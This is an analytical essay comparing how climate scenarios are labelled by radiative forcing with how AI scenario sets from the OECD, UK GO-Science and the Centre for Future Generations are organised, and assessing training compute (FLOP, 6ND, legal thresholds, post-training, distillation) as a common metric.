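Van Vuuren and colleagues give more weight to multi-model comparisons, in which the regional effects of aerosols and land use show no consistent pattern. They say the limited research so far supports treating scenarios with similar global forcing as interchangeable, and they call for more studies. Disagreement between models is only weak evidence that the regional effects are small, because the models could also be simulating them poorly.

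Aerosols and land use also limit how far emissions pathways can be separated from accounts of society. Meinshausen and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate, but they concede that a clean separation is impossible here, because the location of aerosols and farmland depends on the society the modeller assumed. If a researcher combines the climate of SSP3-7.0 with a society that has strict air-quality laws, the simulated rainfall includes the effect of pollution that this society would not have.

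### Different paths to the same end point

The forcing level in a scenario's name describes only the year 2100. The original versions of the two land-use scenarios have the same label, but forcing rose gradually to 4.5 W/m² in one and went above 4.5 before coming back down in the other.

Scenarios with similar end-of-century values can have very different emissions, as the medium and high-to-low scenarios of CMIP7 do. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.9°C and 2.8°C, with uncertainty ranges of 2.2–3.9°C and 2.1–4.0°C. But in the medium scenario the world still emits 34 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, while in high-to-low it removes about 1 billion tonnes more than it emits.

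The temperatures are so close because warming depends mostly on the total CO₂ emitted over time. Between 2024 and 2100, the medium scenario emits 2,814 billion tonnes and high-to-low emits 2,566 billion, only 9% less. High-to-low emits more than medium in the first half of the century and less later.

After 2100 the medium and high-to-low scenarios diverge. In the medium scenario, warming passes 3°C around 2110 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Van Vuuren and colleagues extend all seven scenarios to 2500 with simple assumptions. The medium scenario eventually settles at about 4°C, even though the extension brings its emissions down to net zero. In high-to-low, CO₂ removal grows to 22 billion tonnes a year by 2150 and warming returns to about 1.5°C by 2300. Removal on that scale may exceed what can prudently be stored underground. An engineer designing a sea wall to last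 until 2150 would still need to know which of the two scenarios to plan for, and could not work that out from the temperature in 2100.

Hausfather's table gives temperatures, and these two scenarios may differ more in forcing than in warming in 2100, because warming lags behind forcing. But a forcing value for a single year would still leave out what came before and after, which matters when people judge two scenarios alike by the label alone. A name such as "high-to-low" keeps some of this information because it describes a direction as well as a level.

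### Emissions-driven and concentration-driven runs

In earlier rounds of CMIP, all climate models used the same CO₂ concentrations for a given scenario. For these concentration-driven runs, researchers use a simple model to estimate how much of the emitted CO₂ stays in the air. The full climate models may differ in how much carbon they project forests and oceans will absorb in a warmer world, but these differences cannot change the CO₂ in the simulation. The range of projected warming therefore reflects uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO₂, but not about how much CO₂ remains in the air.

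Sanderson et al. (2024), in *The need for carbon-emissions-driven climate projections in CMIP7*, accept that this was a practical way to let climate modellers and researchers who study society work in parallel, but object that it omits a dominant source of uncertainty about meeting the Paris Agreement, whose targets are limits on warming.

CMIP7 asks modelling groups to use emissions-driven runs for CO₂ if they can, in which each model calculates the concentration from the emissions. Suppose the same emissions lead to 550 ppm in one model and 600 ppm in another. By the formula for CO₂ forcing, the second has about 0.47 W/m² more forcing than the first. The scenario then can't be named after a single forcing value, because forcing is a result of each simulation.

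Under the new method, a model that calculates its own CO₂ can drift from past measured concentrations, and Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to report the drift instead of correcting it. Models without a carbon cycle still need prescribed concentrations, so their results will probably span a narrower range. Groups that use emissions should also run the medium scenario with prescribed concentrations, which will show how much uncertainty the carbon cycle adds. All groups still use prescribed concentrations for methane and nitrous oxide.

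Emissions-driven runs can also test whether planned removals of CO₂ would work. Meinshausen and colleagues explain that under the older design, integrated assessment models calculated how much carbon forests would store without considering how climate change affects the forests. A full climate model can include drought, heat and fire, and in CMIP7 it calculates the carbon stored from the area of new forest it is given. For energy crops with underground storage of CO₂, integrated assessment models still supply the amount removed, because only about a quarter of the 19 modelling teams surveyed could simulate the crops.

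The change also weakens continuity with older research, because the CMIP7 designers did not try to match the forcing levels of the previous round. To compare the two rounds, Hausfather ran both through the same simple climate model and found, for example, that the new low scenario produces the same 1.8°C of warming in 2100 as SSP1-2.6.

### Global warming levels

Researchers studying floods, harvests or heat can compare scenarios by temperature instead of forcing. They choose a global warming level, such as 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and find the 20-year period in which a simulation averages that much warming. They then examine the rainfall and extreme weather of that period, whatever its date. In Hausfather's projections, the high scenario crosses 2°C in the 2040s and 3°C in the 2080s, while the medium scenario crosses them around 2050 and 2110.

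This method compares results by warming level, which is more closely linked to damage than forcing is. Two climate models may project different amounts of warming from the same forcing but similar effects at 2°C. Results also remain usable when estimates of climate sensitivity change, although the expected date of each warming level shifts.

Scenarios that reach the same warming can still have different effects. Shiogama and colleagues advise impact researchers to study the effects of aerosols by comparing SSP3-7.0 with SSP5-8.5 at the same warming level, which is possible only because those effects can differ at the same temperature. Glaciers and sea level respond to warming accumulated over a long time, so they may differ between a world that has just reached 2°C and one that is returning to 2°C after decades above it. The effects on people also depend on the date, because a heat wave at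 3°C of warming would strike a population with different incomes and housing in the 2080s than in 2110.

A warming level also doesn't specify the emissions that would lead to it. A government that wants to stay below 2°C still has to estimate how the carbon cycle and the climate would respond to emissions. Meinshausen and colleagues propose letting research communities start at different points in the chain, such as emissions, concentrations, warming or hazards, and using models to translate between them.

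### A level without its storyline

Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In the highest CMIP7 scenario, CO₂ emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5.

The forcing level can still be useful without the coal-heavy twenty-first century that SSP5-8.5 describes. Sarofim and colleagues consider forcing above 8.5 W/m² very unlikely in 2100, but they put its probability at 7% in 2150 and 20% in 2300. A simulation that reaches this level in 2100 can therefore represent a climate that might occur much later. Researchers can also use it to help estimate the damage from each additional degree, because it passes through many warming levels, and to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

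## How existing AI scenario sets are organized

Governments and research organizations publish AI scenarios in sets so that people can test a plan against several futures. Three recent sets come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. All three distinguish their scenarios largely by how fast AI improves. None names its scenarios after a measured quantity, the way climate researchers named RCP8.5, although the OECD and the Centre add measured quantities as illustrations.

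### Four trajectories and nine scores

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's set of four trajectories. In Progress Stalls, AI systems in 2030 are about as capable as in 2025, though companies keep finding new uses for them. In Progress Slows, systems can carry out clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, they can do many kinds of professional work on a computer that would take a person about a month. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities.

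Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and find the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted expected performance that fits Progress Slows or Progress Continues.

Each trajectory has scores from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD designed the indicators to be understandable, to be relevant to policy, and to cover all critical aspects of AI capability. The table gives the scores for the four trajectories and for two variants of Progress Continues. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

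| Indicator | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
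| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Among the four main trajectories, a faster one never scores lower than a slower one on any indicator, so a reader can rank them without deciding how much each ability matters. This is because Hobbs and colleagues built the trajectories on the assumption that the relative rates of progress on different abilities stay roughly as they are now.

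They relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each trajectory. In Forgetful AI, systems retain little of what they learn after training, which weakens their social interaction and problem solving. In Digital-Only AI, vision and physical skills lag behind. The variants of the slower trajectories include narrow tools that are good at coding and mathematics, simple agents, simple robots, and systems with poor social skills. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence, which scores 5 on all nine indicators, and superintelligence, which exceeds 5 on seven.

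Ranking the variants is harder. Forgetful AI scores higher than Progress Slows on five indicators, including creativity and vision, but lower on social interaction. Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI both total 30 points, compared with 33 for Progress Continues, but they suit different work. A company could give Digital-Only AI a long project on a computer, whereas Forgetful AI would tend to fail if the project required learning along the way. Adding up the scores also assumes that a step from 3 to 4 in vision is worth as much as the same step in language, which the definitions of the levels don't support.

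### The same trajectories as task lengths

Hobbs and colleagues also express the trajectories as time horizons to make them more concrete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One of their charts places all four trajectories on this scale for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The trajectories start from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which could complete 26-minute tasks at that rate.

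The table shows their growth rules and the values they list for a success rate of 50%. The last column is a calculation that applies the same rules to GPT-5's 26 minutes, from August 2025 to mid-2030.

| Trajectory | Growth in task length | Mid-2030, 50% success | Mid-2030, 80% success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | About 8 to 12 hours |
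| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | About 6 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month | More than a month |

The range for Progress Slows depends on whether the first doubling takes seven months or already takes 30% longer. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the rate of acceleration in the last row is fairly arbitrary. AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if there were no acceleration.

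The days in the table are 24 hours long. For scientific questions, for example, Hobbs and colleagues double an observed 741 minutes to get just over 24 hours, which they list as one day. Twenty-four such days are 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. Their month is a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, about 730 hours. They do not extrapolate beyond a month because they assume that task length stops being a useful indicator there. The scale therefore cannot separate Progress Accelerates from either of its variants.

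Software is also only one of seven kinds of task in the projections. In the Progress Continues scenario, the time horizon at 50% success is more than a month for difficult mathematics, 14 days for navigating websites, 2 days for controlling a simulated robot arm and 1 day for driving a car. Choosing software as the common scale hides these differences. Digital-Only AI, for example, could have the same software time horizon as Progress Continues, since it is weaker only in vision and physical skills.

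An advantage of task length is that anyone can compare a projection with later measurements. According to figures from the research organization METR, cited in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours at 50% success by February 2026, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. In the Progress Stalls scenario, task length is only 4 hours in mid-2030. That projection was already out of date in the month the OECD published it, because Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025. To check the 1-to-5 scores in the same way, someone would first have to assess the new systems on all nine indicators.

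### Two storylines for one level of capability

GO-Science groups five scenarios under three levels of AI capability in 2030. At the lowest level, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At the middle level, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and at the highest, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

GO-Science treats capability as one of six "critical uncertainties", factors it considers both very influential and hard to predict. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six, using research and expert judgment.

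| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A high security score means that systems behave as intended and misuse is less frequent. A high displacement score means that AI mostly replaces workers.

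Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI with almost the same capabilities. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold back adoption, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, businesses adopt cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Productivity rises, but so do layoffs and cyberattacks.

The two scenarios at the middle level also assume the same technology, AI that can automate most tasks a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of this work and overall unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones.

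These pairs resemble two societies in the same row of the climate matrix. A climate researcher can also keep the society the same and vary the forcing, but GO-Science's set does not allow this kind of comparison because no storyline appears at more than one level of capability. Take-Off, the only scenario at the highest level, combines very capable AI with an arms race and unsafe systems, so a reader cannot separate the effects of capability from those of the other two.

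Technology is not quite constant within the pairs either. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limited computing power, limits to current designs and a shortage of specialized data. In Open Frontier, it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. Society therefore affects how capable AI becomes as well as the consequences. GO-Science also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that laws or high costs, for instance, could keep people from using very capable systems.

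The scenarios are few because GO-Science selects them from a larger number of combinations. For the set it developed in 2023, it took the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 possible combinations. It checked the outcomes against one another and kept the 13 combinations that seemed coherent. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses the same method, with labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty.

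GO-Science excludes any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test how a policy would perform in each scenario. The SSPs leave out new climate policy for a similar reason. But GO-Science excludes only UK intervention, and other governments still act in its scenarios, for example by restricting chip exports or, in Augmented Growth, by agreeing on international safety standards.

### Nine yes-or-no parameters

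The Centre for Future Generations lists the SSPs among its inspirations. It credits them with combining narratives and numbers, and treats them as a reminder to place AI within wider patterns of governance and inequality. It did not adopt their separation of social conditions from the level of forcing.

Its team began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI and reduced them to nine. To avoid counting the same influence twice, they looked for factors that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped "upstream" factors, such as a global economic crisis, which matter mainly through their effect on something else. They also dropped "downstream" factors, which largely follow from the others. Job loss was one of these, because it depends heavily on how autonomous AI systems are. GO-Science, by contrast, gave labour displacement its own axis.

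The nine remaining parameters are yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably perform common cognitive tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI speed up AI research and development at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a robust method for giving very capable AI systems their developers' goals?
- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
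- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations)?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched major projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development?

Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. The team examined the answers in pairs and triplets and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not make AI such a high priority in that case.

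Selecting scenarios for relevance is less strict than selecting them for consistency. The team left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. They considered it plausible, but thought cases of misuse would be more useful to policymakers. In the climate matrix, by contrast, some cells are empty because modellers tried and failed to produce a scenario for them.

The Centre describes four exclusions of this kind, which together would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations by similarity into about ten narratives and revised them with outside experts. This produced five scenarios, each with two endings: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

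*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) plots five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. It says that these dimensions are not precisely defined and that the positions are approximate.

The Centre also used the storylines and outside data to estimate two quantities for each scenario. The first is the computing power used in each year's largest training run. The second is the score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, where 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution.

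Quite different scenarios end up with similar scores on RE-Bench. Licensed Utopia, an ending of Diplomacy in which AI research advances cautiously, approaches 1.6 to 1.7. Take-off reaches 1.7 and then rises by only about 0.1, even though AI later becomes superintelligent. The Centre expects the benchmark to fail to capture most progress beyond about 1.7.

### Ordering, society and policy compared

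| Set | What orders the scenarios | Type of scale | Treatment of society | Treatment of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress in AI capability | Four named categories with scores from 1 to 5, and task length as an illustration | A possible cause of faster or slower progress | A possible cause of faster or slower progress |
| GO-Science | Level of capability, then five other uncertainties | Judged scores from 1 to 5 | Scored and described in every scenario | UK policy excluded, other countries' policies included |
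| Centre for Future Generations | Combinations of nine parameters, later arranged by speed and concentration | Yes or no, then two approximate axes | Part of the parameters and the storylines | Part of the parameters and the storylines |

The OECD's trajectories are the closest of the three to forcing pathways, because quite different societies can share a trajectory, as they can share a level of forcing. Hobbs and colleagues name several possible causes for each trajectory, including technical limits, investment, public attitudes and policy, but do not say how it would change society. For example, progress could stall because the technology reached a limit while investment and public acceptance remained high, or because the public turned against AI.

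appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* also keeps to the technology. It has three projections that differ in the speed of capability development, intended as one input to fuller scenarios.

### One scenario from each set on a common scale

Progress Continues, Augmented Growth and Big AI describe similar technology. In all three, AI systems do long tasks towards goals that people set, and people still supervise them to some extent. If the sets had a common metric, readers should be able to tell which of the three has the most capable AI.

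| Possible scale | Progress Continues (OECD) | Augmented Growth (GO-Science) | Big AI (Centre for Future Generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 24 days for software, at 50% success | "A month or longer", with no success rate | No figure |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 on each of nine indicators | 3 | No score |
| Largest training run | About 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030, on current trends | No figure | Grows threefold a year at first, then more slowly |

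Augmented Growth and Progress Continues both mention work that takes a person about a month, but their order by task length depends on what GO-Science means by a month, which it does not define. Augmented Growth is well below the 576 hours of Progress Continues if the month is one of full-time work, about 170 hours, but above it if the month is a calendar month of 730 hours.

The choice of success rate could also change the order. At 80% success, Progress Continues has a time horizon of about 150 hours, slightly less than a working month. The OECD figure also applies only to software, while GO-Science seems to mean a wider range of work. Big AI cannot be ranked because the Centre's parameter for AI agents is the number of steps in a task, and five steps might take ten minutes or a week.

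The same score means different things on the two scales, though both run from 1 to 5. On the OECD's indicators, 5 is roughly human level. On GO-Science's capability scale, AI already matches an average person at most cognitive tasks at 3, and it outperforms experts at 5. Even a GO-Science score of 1 implies systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so Progress Stalls would fall below 1 on that scale.

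Training compute has an exact unit, and the OECD and the Centre both give enough information for a rough comparison. GO-Science mentions shortages of computing power in Augmented Growth but gives no amount. The years also differ, because the OECD's projections are for mid-2030, while the storylines of Big AI end in 2029.

Even within the Centre's own set, the same amount of compute can produce different levels of capability. In The Plateau, the fictional company FrontierAI trains a model in 2027 with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In one ending, the model is only modestly better at planning and working reliably, and investors lose interest. In the other, the same training run produces a system that works reliably for much longer periods, and a competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability four months later.

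## Training compute as the common metric

Training compute is the candidate metric closest to a physical measurement. Its usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Multiplying a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, by its running time gives the total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

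### Estimating the compute of a training run

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a short formula gives the approximate total:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Working backwards through the model to find out how to change the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, two to calculate how the error depends on that parameter and two to pass the error back to the previous layer.

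Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10¹¹ and by 1.56 × 10¹³ gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 20,000 A100 chips about ten weeks at full speed. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the others in a long text. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number used per token.

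### Why compute is an attractive measure

A developer has to choose N and D before training starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance. Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out chips could check the amount used without seeing the model's design or data. They estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. An author who puts a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in a scenario can work out how many chips and how much electricity it would need, and whether anyone could supply them by the scenario's date.

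Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), both cited by Heim and Koessler, found that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls smoothly and fairly predictably as training compute increases. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers should increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses the same compute as training one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, but their losses may differ.

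Some later evidence suggests that scaling still works. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, fits a trend to the benchmark results of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, and extends it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That model, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, matched or exceeded the trend. This is an informal test on one family of models, and it uses benchmark scores instead of loss.

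### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, official text as of July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. Three US states have set their thresholds ten times higher.

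| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Rules for general-purpose models apply since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed July 2026, with duties starting in January 2027 and January 2028 |

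The EU dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the state dates come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Federal rules could still override the state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework at the start of September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

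Exceeding the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The law thus allows for models whose capabilities are higher or lower than their compute would suggest.

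### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably broke this pattern by using less than GPT-4.5. It still considers GPT-5 the better model at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If one scenario had described GPT-4.5 and another GPT-5, ranking the scenarios by training compute would have put them in the wrong order of capability.

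Epoch AI attributes the reversal to changes in how developers divide compute between pre-training, where a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, where developers refine it for particular uses. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use reinforcement learning in post-training. In this method, the model attempts problems, often with a long chain of reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

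Developers had typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the new methods with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give similar performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

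Epoch AI also reports that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In the same illustration, tripling post-training adds $4 million and tripling pre-training adds $400 million, so an extra FLOP of post-training was about a hundred times as useful as an extra FLOP of pre-training. Radiative forcing does not have this problem, because a watt per square metre from methane causes nearly the same warming as one from carbon dioxide.

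Other models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold each year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep growing so fast. If it was right, compute and capability may be rising together again, but a scenario that runs to 2035 would have to assume that no one finds another method that weakens the link between them.

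### Compute at the time of use

Developers and users can also improve a model's results after training. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and use another program to pick the best. Both methods take more compute to run the model. This inference compute is not part of the training total.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since generation does not need the backward pass used in training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a million tokens of reasoning would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one part in 47 million of its training compute. A user could therefore apply a thousand times more compute than usual to a difficult question and still use far less than training a larger model would require.

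*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a legal threshold might, with more inference compute, become as capable as one above it. The gains tend to level off, and raising the plateau takes substantial research, so a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. But the same paper includes results in which performance had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase.

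Adding inference compute to the metric would create a different problem, because the total would depend on how people use the model. The same model could answer billions of simple questions or spend weeks on a few research problems. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attaches duties to inference compute.

Counting FLOP at the time of use would also miss increases in how much work each operation does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

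### What counts as training

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024 the choice made little difference to the total. Since then, Epoch AI has cited an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months if pre-training compute stayed the same.

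Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", makes the boundary harder to draw. Suppose developers train a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters, whose developers train it on 10 trillion tokens in all.

| What the student's total includes | Compute (FLOP) |
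|---|---|
| Its own training | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the generation of the teacher's text | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The first two totals are below the EU threshold, and the third is more than six times the threshold. All three are defensible. The student could not have learned what it did without the teacher, which is a reason to count the teacher's training. But if every student's total includes that training, the same operations are counted many times.

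Training compute also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

### How much is known about recent models

Developers of leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, training tokens or total training compute, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a confidence level for each estimate. Epoch AI inferred its low-precision estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

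Even such estimates are hard to find for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI published ten data insights between 16 September and 18 November 2026, and none gives the training compute of a 2026 model, including the one that ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders cannot check this without a figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five large developers, but a company's total does not show how much it used for any one model.

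Regulators may know more than the public. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of expecting it to, and include their compute estimate and method. Scenario writers can't use these figures while they stay confidential. Climate researchers can measure the gases in the air and compare today's forcing with any pathway, but an AI scenario labelled by training compute might not have a reliable starting point.

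### Compute as a filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. She points out that small models now often outperform much larger ones. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

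This example is weaker than it looks, because the smaller model had far more training data. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon 180B used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama-3 8B used 7.2 × 10²³. Llama-3 8B still did better, but with about a fifth of the compute, a smaller gap than the 22-fold difference in size.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each link is imperfect. A small improvement in loss can come with a jump in some capability, and performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it gets better. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter to select models for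 closer examination. Tests of a model's capabilities then help decide which safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for further assessment.

A training compute threshold can work as a filter despite many errors, because it only has to separate the few models worth examining from the thousands that are not. If it catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. Scenario writers need more from a metric, because they want to compare how advanced AI is in two scenarios that may both be far above any threshold. Heim and Koessler consider capability tests and effective compute better proxies for risk, and prefer training compute mainly because it is easier to measure, especially before a model exists. That advantage matters less to someone writing about 2035, who can stipulate the capabilities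 of an imaginary model.

A fixed level of compute also becomes less distinctive as more models reach it. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 by the end of 2028. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves with the distribution of models released each year. This could keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would not suit scenarios, because the same label would refer to different amounts of compute in 2027 and 2035.

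### Training compute against the six conditions

Training compute only partly meets the condition of additivity. Operations can be summed exactly, but the same total can produce different capabilities. A FLOP of post-training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training, and two separate models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶. Scenario authors must also choose which model represents the scenario, because training compute is measured per model, whereas forcing is a total for the whole planet. The Centre for Future Generations uses the largest training run of each year, which does not necessarily produce the most capable model.

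Training compute alone is not an adequate common metric, because two models with the same training compute can differ in capability depending on their data, post-training and inference compute.

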